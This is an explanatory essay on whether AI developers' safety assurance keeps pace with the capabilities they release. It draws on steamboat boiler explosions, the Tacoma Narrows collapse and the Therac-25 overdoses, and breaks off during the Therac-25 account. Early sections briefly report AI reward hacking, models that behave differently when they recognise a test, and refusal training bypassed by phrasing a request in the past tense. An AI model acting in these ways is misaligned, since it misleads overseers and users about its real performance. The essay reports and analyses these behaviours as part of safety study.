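# Whether AI developers' understanding of safety keeps pace with what they ship

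## What building and assuring mean, and how they come apart

Building a system means giving it capabilities, or what it can do when it works, while assuring it means gathering grounds for confidence that it will be safe in use, through tests, analysis of the design, records of past accidents and argument. The two can advance at different speeds. Many researchers say that assurance is falling behind in artificial intelligence (AI), and that developers release increasingly capable systems before anyone has worked out how those systems fail.

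The claim mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. These models power chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, as well as agents, which use tools to take actions over many steps, such as running code or browsing the web. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed.

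### How developers make a frontier model

An ordinary program consists of instructions that somebody wrote. A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections that each have a numerical strength, or weight. A large model has billions or trillions of weights, and nobody sets them by hand.

Developers start with pretraining, in which they collect text from across the internet, clean it and train the network to predict the next word. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make a better one more likely. This training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The base model it produces encodes a great deal about language and the world, but is not yet much use as an assistant.

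Developers then refine the model, partly by showing it good examples and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives rewards for the results. The reward may come from people who rate the answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Much recent progress comes from training models this way to produce a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Reinforcement learning can also lead to reward hacking, in which the model earns the reward without doing the task as intended. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback from human evaluators made a model's answers more convincing to them but no more correct.

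Developers typically alternate between this kind of training and testing until the results look right. They add filters, tools and an interface, release the product, and keep adjusting it afterwards.

Developers rely so heavily on testing because they have no design from which to predict a model's behaviour. An engineer can calculate what weight a steel beam will bear, but *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) shows how different even a small network is, using one that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. When it labels a cat as a dog, nobody can find a faulty line of code and correct it, because the error is spread across many numbers whose individual meanings nobody knows. *AI and World Models* (2026) goes further, arguing that the only way to predict what a large network will do with a given input is to run it on that input. That claim may prove too strong,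 because interpretability research aims to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. But according to Bengio and colleagues, present techniques need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them carelessly.

Test scores can also change sharply during training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* follows OLMo 3, an openly published model, through its pretraining. On one test the model scored 81 per cent, then 0 per cent, then 81.7 per cent, having trained on less than one per cent more text between consecutive readings. The paper reports similar swings in other models and on other tests. Because these models were still in pretraining, the work offers little direct evidence about products on sale, but it does show that developers can obtain a good score without understanding what produced it.

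Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that developers do not understand how their own creations work, and called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026), as quoted in Turing Post's *We Don't Know What They Know*, that the field has no "satisfactory theory of generalization". Generalisation here means what a model does with inputs unlike those in its training, which include almost everything a user types.

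### What a test can and cannot establish

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, and developers usually run it before release. It can show that a model has a capability, but it is much harder to show that a model lacks one, because the result depends so much on how the tester prompts the model. For example, models improved abruptly at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step, so anyone who had tested them without such prompts would have underestimated their ability.

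Reliability is how often a system does its task correctly under stated conditions, and a very capable system can still be unreliable. In evidence from 2025, the best systems completed half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours, but they completed four out of five only when the tasks took a person about 25 minutes. Those lengths were doubling roughly every seven months, so the figures date quickly, but there is still a gap between what systems can do and what they can do reliably.

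A failure mode is a way a system goes wrong. For example, chatbots commonly invent facts and present them with confidence. Some failure modes come from incompetence, and others come from poor alignment. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Researchers once trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, always with the coin in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still moved through the game well, but it ignored the coin and went to the old spot, which wasn't the goal they intended.

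Software engineers distinguish verification from validation. According to GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, Barry Boehm suggested in 1984 that an engineer doing verification asks "am I building the product right?", and one doing validation asks "am I building the right product?" Verification checks a system against its specification, while validation can check whether the specification itself is right. Bernstein's *Software Quality Assurance* makes explicit that the written requirements may fail to capture what people need, in which case a system can satisfy every one of them and still do harm.

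This happens easily with AI models. Predicting the next word is only loosely related to giving accurate help, and "be warm and empathetic" is a risky instruction. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warmer. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more dependable models, so someone checking only warmth and test scores would have missed the problem.

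Passing evaluations is not enough for assurance, because someone still has to argue from the results that the system is safe for its intended use. Older safety-critical industries do this with a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists its parts as an argument, the evidence for it, an objective and a scope. The objective is the most demanding part because a safety case has to show that the system is safe enough, not just that developers tested it with the best available methods. This is hard to show for frontier models because computer scientists cannot yet give robust,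 quantified assurances that a model will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. It is also hard because models have become better at telling a test from real use, and sometimes behave differently in the two.

### Three ways to fall behind

The complaint that builders understand less than they ship conflates three situations. Builders may lack knowledge that already exists (a gap in awareness), nobody may have the knowledge yet (a gap in science), or builders may have it but release systems without acting on it (a gap in practice).

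An imaginary company makes a chatbot that tells parents how much fever medicine to give a child. The medicine comes in two strengths, and every pharmacist knows that parents mix up the bottles, but the developers have never worked in a pharmacy. Their specification requires the right number of millilitres for the child's weight, and their tests are all based on the weaker bottle. The chatbot passes, and then a parent with the stronger bottle gives a double dose. The company could close this gap in awareness at little cost by hiring a pharmacist, reading reports of past dosing accidents, and having the chatbot ask which strength is on the label.

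Now suppose that the company has done all this, and the chatbot still miscalculates the dose once in several thousand conversations. The errors seem to cluster in long, anxious messages full of detail about the child's day. This is plausible, because irrelevant information does lower models' accuracy on mathematical problems. A pharmacist can't help with this, and no AI researcher can say which messages will trigger the error or prove that a retrained model is free of it. Research may one day close this gap in science. In the meantime, the company can work around it, for example by letting the model hold the conversation while an ordinary program calculates the dose from a table. The model could still misread the child's weight, so the parent should see the weight on the screen and confirm it.

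To illustrate a gap in practice, suppose the company's testers find and report, a month before launch, that the chatbot gives adult doses when a parent forgets to mention the child's age. Because a competitor is about to launch and the fix would take six weeks, the managers release the product with a note that it can make mistakes. Someone with the authority to stop the launch would help here, as would a law that made the launch expensive, but more research or a pharmacist would not. Bengio and colleagues find that competition pushes AI companies towards speed, and that there is no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

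A remedy does little good if it addresses the wrong kind of gap. A firm that responds to a gap in practice by funding research puts off fixing it, and a regulator that punishes a firm for what nobody could have known teaches it very little. The categories also shift over time, since a gap in science becomes a gap in awareness when someone publishes the answer, and a gap in practice once the builders have read it. They can also overlap. Builders often know that nobody can bound a system's error rate. If they still sell the system for a use where errors kill, the errors stem from a gap in science, but the decision to sell is a gap in practice.

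Bengio and colleagues mention two studies of failures by real medical chatbots. In one, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 per cent of the medical questions put to them. In the other, models with strong test scores still produced unsafe or ambiguous replies across more than 300,000 real interactions. Neither result identifies the gap responsible, because that would also require some record of who knew what.

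### The case for building first

A respectable opposing view holds that all this is normal. People built useful steam engines long before physicists could explain them, and requiring theory to come first would have prevented many good inventions. Machine learning researchers similarly argue that much safety knowledge comes only from use, because no group of testers can imagine everything that millions of people will try. There is good evidence for this. After developers trained models to refuse harmful requests, researchers found that putting a request in the past tense could be enough to get around the training. Some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may show up only when people depend on a system for real work. On this view, releasing a product to a few users and then to more is a way of doing the research. There is also some support for this view in the record, since many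 kinds of failure, including invented facts, became less common through 2025 while commercial use grew.

*Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) draws the opposite lesson from the same engines, arguing that people needed a scientific understanding of steam to prevent disasters. The two lessons can both be true, because theory may arrive late and still be what ends the accidents. The disagreement would then be about the years before the theory arrives and who gets hurt during them.

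Learning from use works well when failures are visible, each one is small, and news of them reaches the builders. AI meets these conditions unevenly. A parent who gives a slightly wrong dose may never find out. Reporting of AI incidents is patchy, and there is little systematic data on most harms. A few models underlie a very large number of products, so one fault can appear in all of them at once, and a developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights for anyone to download. The argument for learning from use is also only a defence of acting despite gaps in the science, so it doesn't excuse a company that never asked a pharmacist, or one that shelved its testers' report and launched anyway.

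### What would count as keeping pace

It is fairer to judge developers by what they know and have done by the day of release than to require a complete theory of the system, a standard few technologies have ever met. They should be able to name the main ways the system fails in the use they are selling it for and say roughly how often, with evidence from similar conditions. They should have fixed or contained the failures they know about. For failures nobody has thought of, they should have kept exposure small enough to find them early and have a way to withdraw the system. How well developers need to meet these conditions depends on the stakes. A chatbot that writes birthday verses can be released with much weaker assurance than one that gives medication doses.

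Keeping pace also means that the answers remain valid from one release to the next. A developer can learn more about safety every year and still fall behind if its systems move into new and riskier uses faster than it learns.

Judging a particular technology by this standard takes the same questions each time, whether the object is a boiler or an AI agent:

- What had the builders made, and what were people using it for?
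- What did the builders know about the ways it could fail?
- What did nobody know at the time?
- What did someone know and not act on?
- What closed the gap, if anything did?

The fourth question is the easiest to answer unfairly, because after an accident the one memo that predicted it looks obvious and the many that predicted other things are forgotten. Documents written before the accident are therefore better evidence than later recollections, and a warning is better evidence if it was specific enough to act on. The cases are also a biased sample, because investigators study disasters and rarely look into releases that were half-understood but hurt nobody. Famous failures can show how the gaps arise and what closes them, but not how often half-understood releases cause no harm.

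## Steam boilers and suspension bridges

### Why engineers raised the pressure

People on both sides of the argument about building first cite the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen designed a practical piston engine around 1700, and James Watt later greatly improved it. Watt's engines ran on steam at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have given more power at lower cost, but Watt opposed it because he expected boilers to explode. His patent expired in 1800, and Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States soon brought out high-pressure engines, which had no condenser and used steam directly to push a piston. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who studies safety, tells this history in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992), which the IEEE Product Safety Engineering Society's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted in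 2021.

The new engines were crude, but they suited the American West, where boat owners had plenty of fuel and little capital or skilled labour. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) estimate that steamboat traffic on the western rivers grew from about 31 million passenger-miles in 1825 to 1.2 billion in 1851.

### How a boiler bursts

A typical riverboat boiler was a wrought-iron cylinder about 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with walls a quarter of an inch thick. Steam pressure tends to split the cylinder along its length. The stress in the wall is roughly the pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness, so at a steam pressure of 110 psi the stress in a sound wall is about 9,200 psi. If corrosion halves the wall's thickness, the stress doubles. Poor or overheated plate fails at a lower stress.

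Overheating usually began with low water. Water cooled the metal next to the fire, but the pumps that fed early boilers ran off the engine's main shaft and stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fires burning at landings because raising steam again took time. As the water level fell, the fire overheated the exposed metal and weakened it, which is why most explosions happened at or near docks.

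A safety valve releases steam before the pressure becomes dangerous, unless it sticks or someone holds it shut. Operators had a financial reason to hold it shut, because higher pressure got more work from the engine. According to a history quoted in *Why programs fail and get hacked* (Yodaiken, 2005), a boiler exploded at Greenwich in 1803 after a labourer stopped the engine without releasing the valve, while the boy trained to run it was off catching eels. Even a working valve cannot save a boiler that has become too weak for its normal pressure. When the wall splits, the hot water inside flashes into steam. The National Board, an American boiler inspectors' body, compares the expansion to the contents of a five-gallon bin filling a living room in a split second.

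Engineers of the time knew from experience that low water was associated with explosions, but they didn't know why. One popular theory was that water in the boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then exploded. Another was that water entering a boiler full of very hot steam turned to vapour so violently that it burst the shell. Some blamed electricity, and a trade magazine was still attacking that idea in March 1872, according to the online collection *Boiler Explosions*. These theories did harm because they drew attention away from thin plates and empty boilers.

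### More explosions, safer journeys

The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848 killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097. The historian Louis Hunter later put the deaths at about 3,270. These figures suggest a technology out of control, which is how Leveson describes it.

Langlois and colleagues divided the explosions on the western rivers by the distance people travelled. Their yearly rates average about 0.044 explosions per million person-miles in 1825–29 and 0.009 in 1847–51, a fall of four-fifths before any effective law. But traffic grew so quickly that the number of explosions still rose, from about 17 in the first of those five-year periods to about 68 in the second. The extra deaths were real, but anyone who judges a fast-growing technology by its number of accidents can miss that it is becoming safer to use.

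Most of this early improvement came from boilermakers and mechanics, who made many small changes to machinery and working practice. Several of the more important changes were spreading around 1850. Wrought iron replaced brittle cast iron at the ends of boilers, glass gauges showed the water level, and a separate "doctor pump" kept water flowing into the boilers when the boat stopped.

### The experiments and the two laws

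In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The Treasury responded by funding a study at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science. Historians consider this the first federal research grant. Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache studied gauges, iron plate and the alloys used in safety plugs, and blew up test boilers in a quarry. They proved that water did not decompose inside a boiler. They found that injecting water into very hot steam lowered the pressure, and that adding more water lowered it further. They also showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure.

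This closed part of the gap in science, but few people on the rivers heard about it. The Institute published the report in its own journal and printed only 500 separate copies. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued long extracts in a run of 10,000. For more than a decade before that, the problem was largely a lack of awareness.

Practice also lagged behind what people knew. Crews knew that low water was dangerous even without a theory to explain it, but in 1832 Congress considered and did not pass a bill to ban raising steam in a stopped boat without enough water. Watt's warnings about high-pressure boilers are harder to judge. He was right that they would kill people, but he also sold the competing engine, and Trevithick accused him of exaggerating an explosion to damage a rival. According to Langlois and colleagues, low-pressure boiler explosions had injured more Americans before 1832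 than high-pressure ones.

Congress finally acted in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The new law required an inspection every six months but gave inspectors no criteria. The boat owner paid the inspector five dollars a visit, his only income from the work, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. Even an honest inspector could learn little about a boiler's strength just by looking at it. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages. Langlois and colleagues found that the law had no measurable effect on explosions.

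The law of 1852 gave inspectors a definite test. Every year they had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times its working level, which could not exceed 110 psi. Water barely compresses, so a boiler that fails this test leaks or splits without exploding. Inspectors could use it to find out whether a boiler was strong enough without knowing what causes explosions. The test cannot show what will happen when the metal overheats, so the law also required an adequate water supply, along with stamped iron plate and a safety valve in a locked case that the crew could not tamper with. The government now paid the inspectors, and they licensed engineers, some of whom had previously served apprenticeships of only three months.

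Langlois and colleagues extended the earlier downward trend to estimate what would have happened without the new law. From 1853 to 1860, explosions per mile were a little over a third of the projected rate. That is good evidence that the law worked, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the doctor pump and the glass gauge were spreading at the same time, and a projection from 27 years of erratic data could easily be wrong.

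### Factories, insurers and the ASME code

The 1852 law covered steamboats but not factory or locomotive boilers, which continued to explode as pressures rose. The typical pressure setting was 30 psi in 1850 and 80 psi in 1890, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *The True Harnessing of Steam*. More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the 1880s.

Private insurers filled some of the gap. An insurer has to pay when a boiler it covers bursts, so it has reason to inspect the boiler first and refuse a bad one. But these inspections did little about owners who chose not to insure. In 1897, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company still counted 365 explosions in the United States.

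In March 1905 an old backup boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. Inspectors had examined the inside of the boiler about a year earlier and the outside a month earlier, according to the New England Historical Society. But they had no state code to apply, because no state had a legal code for boilers before the disaster, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*.

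Volunteers working through the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code, which appeared in 1914–15. By ASME's account, it was the first comprehensive standard for the design, construction, inspection and testing of boilers. It began as a single book of 114 small pages and has grown to 28 books, 12 of them about nuclear plant components. ASME credits the code with a great contribution to public safety. That is plausible, but ASME is judging its own work, and we can't infer from the code's growth how many explosions it prevented.

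A comparison with Britain gives stronger evidence for compulsory standards. Britain enforced high standards in the later nineteenth century, and in 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people there and 383 in the United States, according to Leveson. The United States had about twice as many people, and perhaps more boilers per person, but these differences are unlikely to explain 27 times as many deaths. A difference in theoretical knowledge can't explain it either, because engineers in both countries could read the same physics textbooks.

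### Did the engine come before the theory?

The steam engine came before thermodynamics. Sadi Carnot published his analysis of heat engines in 1824, more than a century after Newcomen's engine, and physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has used this history to defend building before theory. But James Watt did have some science to draw on, since he knew the chemist Joseph Black and discussed Black's discovery of latent heat with him.

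The saying is much less helpful about safety. Thermodynamics explains how much work an engine can get from heat, but boilers killed people because hot or rusty iron tore. Engineers learned a good deal about steam in the cylinder while they still misunderstood the boiler. They needed to know about materials, water levels and how crews behaved, and they learned most of it from experiments and accidents.

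Better workmanship, pressure tests, inspection and codes were mainly what reduced explosions. The timing is hard to explain otherwise. The explosion rate was falling before the Franklin Institute began its work and dropped sharply after 1852, but Leveson writes that engineers did not understand how boilers generate steam until well after mid-century. The experiments still mattered because they disproved false theories and gave lawmakers better advice. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than regulation, but their figures show the effect of the 1852 law much more clearly than any effect of the research.

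### Leveson's comparison with software

Leveson uses this history to warn about software that controls dangerous machines. Engines improved faster than boilers, just as computer hardware had improved faster than the methods for writing reliable programs. Steam engineers had little training, and she found that some people building safety-critical software did not understand the machines it controlled. Owners and operators took most of the blame for boiler explosions, though the design was often at fault, and she sees the same habit in modern accident reports.

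Her most telling parallel concerns safety devices based on a wrong idea of what causes failures. Steam engineers fitted lead plugs that were supposed to melt when a boiler overheated, but boilers kept exploding. Software engineers had several teams write the same program separately, ran all the versions and took the majority answer. The majority can be wrong if several versions fail on the same input, and a series of experiments cast doubt on the assumption that they would usually fail on different ones.

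She advised keeping designs simple and retaining independent hardware protections, which the makers of the Therac-25 radiation machine had removed. She compared two computerised systems for shutting down nuclear reactors. A Canadian one had about 6,000 lines of simple code, which engineers could check with mathematical methods as well as tests. A British one, then under review, had 100,000 lines and ran on 300 to 400 microprocessors, and she judged that it could not be verified with sophisticated methods.

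The comparison is weak in several places. Her account of the steamboats assumes that the danger steadily worsened, which the mileage figures contradict. She also writes that "safe high-pressure engines required a deeper scientific foundation", but the 1852 law, which she praises, worked before that foundation was complete.

A more serious difficulty is that software has no equivalent of the water-pressure test. A boiler that holds 165 psi will also hold 110, at least until it corrodes or overheats, so one test covers all lower pressures. A program that handles a hard input may still fail on an easier one. Boilers were also alike enough to share a safety code, because western steamboats had settled on one basic design by the end of the 1830s. *Engineering and Software Engineering* argues that too many areas of software lack standard designs, which makes it harder to carry lessons from one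 product to the next. The comparison therefore makes a better case for modest designs and enforced standards than for expecting software to become safe the way boilers did.

### Stretching a design that works

Boiler makers often knew there was a danger but could not explain it. Bridge builders, by contrast, have sometimes seen no reason to look for danger in a design that had worked for decades.

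A suspension bridge's roadway hangs from flexible cables slung over towers, so it needs something to stop it bending and rippling. Wind destroyed several nineteenth-century suspension bridges. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied earlier failures before choosing his own methods. He ran deep steel or iron frameworks, called stiffening trusses, along the roadway and added diagonal stays.

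Around 1900 the Austrian engineer Josef Melan developed deflection theory, which treats the cables and roadway as sharing the load. A heavy cable under great tension is hard to pull out of shape, so a long, heavy bridge needs less stiffening to carry its traffic. Leon Moisseiff applied the theory to New York's Manhattan Bridge (1909), which had a stiffening truss 25 feet deep. The nearby Williamsburg Bridge (1903), designed by the older method, had needed a truss 40 feet deep. The George Washington Bridge (1931) worked well with almost no truss. But it weighed 31,000 pounds per foot of deck, according to Brady's *The 30-year failure cycle*.

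The theory was sound for the loads it described. But the deep trusses had also protected bridges from the wind, so well that by the 1900s designers had probably stopped thinking about that danger.

### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

In the 1930s Washington State planned a bridge across an arm of Puget Sound. Clark Eldridge, a state engineer, designed one with a 2,600-foot main span and a 25-foot truss, at an estimated cost of $11 million. Federal funders thought this too expensive. Moisseiff proposed a span of 2,800 feet with solid steel girders only 8 feet deep, and the final funding was $6.4 million. *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* (Griggs, 2022) describes how the state adopted this design over Eldridge's objections.

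The main span was 350 times as long as the girders were deep. In Eldridge's design the ratio was 104, and the customary limit was about 150, according to American Heritage's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Falling Down*. The span was also 72 times the width between the girders, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge. The deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, so Moisseiff kept the slenderness of the earlier bridge without most of its weight.

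The designers calculated how the bridge would carry its own weight and the traffic, and how far a steady wind would push it sideways. Three engineers reviewed the plans in August 1938. They had no time to check the stresses in the cables and trusses, and relied instead on their "full confidence in Mr. Moisseiff." They decided that the only limit on how narrow the bridge could be was how far the roadway could lean before it alarmed drivers, and that Moisseiff could safely have made the span much longer. Another reviewer, T. L. Condon, admitted that he was not qualified to check such a long bridge, but recommended that the state consider widening it.

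None of them worked out what would happen if the wind set the roadway moving. When a flat deck twists, it meets the wind at a different angle, so the force on it changes. If the wind adds more energy during one twist than the bridge loses through friction, the next twist is larger. A static calculation cannot show this because it assumes the deck stays still.

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge began to move during construction, and after it opened in July 1940 drivers saw cars ahead of them disappear behind waves in the road. The state tried hydraulic buffers and extra cables, and asked Frederick Farquharson of the University of Washington to test a model in a wind tunnel. He suggested rounded panels to guide the wind around the girders, and the state ordered the steel for them in early November. On 7 November, in a wind of about 42 miles an hour, the up-and-down motion suddenly became a twisting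 motion. The roadway tilted 45 degrees each way until most of the main span fell into the water. Everyone on the bridge escaped.

Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff (1941), in *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, reported to the federal government that the bridge had been strong enough for all the static forces designers usually considered. They blamed the collapse on its extreme flexibility and low capacity to absorb dynamic forces. They doubted that remedies like the ones under way could have saved it, and found some evidence that streamlining would have made the twisting worse. Ammann was not a detached judge, because he had worked extensively with Moisseiff and their Bronx-Whitestone Bridge had similar, smaller movements.

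All three kinds of gap contributed. There was a gap in science because nobody had a good theory of the twisting, and engineers continued to argue about its exact cause for decades. But the literature described earlier wind failures, and several recent suspension bridges had moved alarmingly, including the Thousand Islands Bridge, where the oscillations were potentially destructive. Anyone who put these facts together had reason to test a model before building, so the decision to trust the static calculations came mostly from a gap in awareness.

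The months after opening are harder to classify. The authorities knew about the motion and paid for research, but they left the bridge open while they looked for a way to stop it. I would call this only partly a gap in practice, because hardly anyone involved thought the motion was dangerous. Even Eldridge, who had fought the design, told a newspaper that the bouncing did not affect the bridge's safety. He had preferred a proven design, but that does not mean he predicted this failure.

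The replacement Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in 1950 with trusses 33 feet deep, a wider deck and open grates to let the wind through. Wind-tunnel tests guided the design, and an advisory board of leading engineers studied the wider problem from 1942 to 1954, according to ASCE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridges*. Builders could use extra steel to make bridges safe while the theory was incomplete. The 1941 investigators had said that engineers already knew enough to build a safe suspension bridge while the research continued, and that better theory would mainly make it cheaper.

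### Sibly and Walker's pattern

Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker examined 143 structural accidents in a 1977 paper and picked out a handful of bridge failures with a common history. In each, engineers had extended an accepted design until something that had been unimportant in smaller versions became decisive. Brady summarises the technical causes:

| Failure | Type of bridge | What the design handled badly |
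|---|---|---|
| Dee, 1847 | Cast-iron girders with wrought-iron ties | Sideways buckling and twisting of the girders |
| Tay, 1879 | Iron truss | Wind load |
| Quebec, 1907 | Steel cantilever | Buckling of compressed members |
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | Suspension | Motion driven by the wind |
| Milford Haven and West Gate, 1970 | Steel box girder | Buckling of imperfect, welded plates |

Buckling shows why size can matter. Doubling only the length of a slender column cuts the load at which it buckles to a quarter. A designer who scales up a successful bridge and checks only whether the steel can resist crushing can miss this. More precise arithmetic won't help if it leaves out the relevant effect. Joachim Scheer surveyed bridge failures and found hardly any that more detailed calculation would have prevented (reviewed by The Happy Pontist in *Failed Bridges*, 2010).

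The failures came 32, 28, 33 and 30 years apart. Sibly and Walker suggested that one generation of engineers might lose touch with the reasoning of the last in about that time, but they offered the interval as a point for discussion rather than a serious observation. Extending the pattern, Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian at Duke University, speculated in the early 1990s that a major bridge, probably a cable-stayed one, would fail around 2000. Cable-stayed bridges, whose decks hang from straight cables attached directly to towers, were getting longer and showing unexpected vibrations.

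No such bridge collapsed. In American Scientist (2004), Petroski instead counted two new footbridges, the Solferino in Paris (1999) and the Millennium Bridge in London (2000), which had swayed so much that their operators closed them. Both fit the mechanism well, because their designers had ignored the small sideways push of people walking. But he had forecast a catastrophic failure of a different type of bridge, and neither footbridge fell. Discover later suggested that the 2007 collapse in Minneapolis might be the missing disaster, "only seven years late", although Petroski excluded it because undersized connecting plates had caused it. A prediction this flexible is very hard to refute, and the next test, around 2030, will mean little unless someone specifies beforehand which failures would count.

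Five dates chosen from 143 accidents cannot establish a cycle, and some of the cases fit the mechanism poorly. Petroski notes that none of the Tay Bridge's spans went beyond what engineers of the time had experience with, and investigators found the bridge badly designed, built and maintained. The chief consultant on the Quebec Bridge never visited the site. *Analysis of Structural Failures* (Blockley, 1977) studied 23 major accidents and found that human error of one kind or another was the dominant cause.

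The mechanism is still worth taking seriously, because Tacoma Narrows shows it clearly and the footbridges show it again. *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012) reports Sibly's finding that the failures he studied followed periods of longer spans, more slender structures, growing confidence in analysis or shrinking safety margins. Engineers can watch for all of these signs before a bridge fails. The same signs would have raised false alarms too, since the George Washington Bridge also pushed the theory well beyond earlier practice and is still standing. But a few weeks of wind-tunnel tests after a false alarm cost very little compared with a bridge.

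## The Therac-25 radiation machine and the limits of testing software

The makers of the Therac-25, a Canadian machine for treating cancer with radiation, left out safety devices and expected a computer program to do the same job. They knew what the devices were for, whereas the designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge did not realise that the deep trusses they left out had been protecting bridges from the wind. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses.

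*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. No official investigation took place, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, so we know only part of how the company wrote and checked the software.

### Two beams and a turntable

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons into a beam that could destroy tumours. For a shallow tumour, it aimed the electrons at the patient. For a deeper one, it fired them at a target that turned them into X-rays, which a cone-shaped filter then evened out. The filter absorbed so much of the beam that X-ray treatment needed an electron current about 100 times as strong. The main danger in a machine like this is that the strong beam could come on without the target and filter in its path.

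The equipment for both treatments sat on a turntable. One position held magnets that spread a weak electron beam over a safe area, and another held the X-ray target and filter. A third held a mirror and a light, which showed the operator where the beam would land. The beam was never supposed to come on in that position.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) had built the earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20 with the French firm CGR. Both were older designs with a computer added for convenience, and they kept their interlocks, the circuits and mechanical devices that block the beam when something is out of place. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and relied on software for many of these checks.

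One programmer wrote the Therac-25 software over several years, starting from the Therac-6 program and borrowing routines from the Therac-20. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he said he meant "2,700 hours of use".

### Six overdoses

AECL installed eleven machines, and some ran for two years without a known accident. A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation), and 1,000 rads to the whole body can kill. The doses below are rough estimates, because clinics that later simulated the faults measured very different amounts.

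| Accident | Estimated dose (rads) | Harm to the patient | AECL's first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, June 1985 | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Said the suspected fault was impossible |
| Hamilton, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of her cancer | Blamed a switch, but could not reproduce the failure |
| Yakima, December 1985 | Unknown, probably lower | Needed surgery and skin grafts; survived | Said the machine could not have caused the injury |
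| Tyler, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died five months later | Said an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical problem |
| Tyler, April 1986 | About 25,000 | Brain damage; died three weeks later | Could not reproduce the fault until the hospital explained how |
| Yakima, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications; already terminally ill | Checked the hardware for a week, then found a software fault |

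In Tyler, Texas, the operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return to accept the remaining entries. The screen showed that the beam was ready. When she turned it on, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. According to the display, the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units she had requested, so she pressed "P" to proceed. The patient had felt a burning shock and was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

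Pressing "P" was normal practice. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, nearly all harmless. The low reading was misleading because the concentrated beam had overwhelmed the instruments that measured the dose.

AECL's replies made it harder for hospitals to work out what was happening. After the Hamilton accident, it redesigned the switch and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude" (100,000 times), but it told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure what had caused the accident. The physicist at Yakima later wrote that the claimed improvement was one reason staff did not suspect the machine when a patient developed strange burns. In February 1986, AECL told Yakima that there had apparently been no similar injuries elsewhere, although it had investigated the one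 at Hamilton seven months earlier.

After the second Tyler accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator until they could reproduce the message. They found that it depended on how quickly she edited the prescription.

### The two software faults

The Therac-25's program switched rapidly between several tasks, which communicated through shared memory. One task recorded what the operator typed. Another read the chosen treatment, set the beam to match and then spent about eight seconds adjusting magnets. It was supposed to keep checking for changes by the operator during those eight seconds, but a bug made it stop checking after the first short wait.

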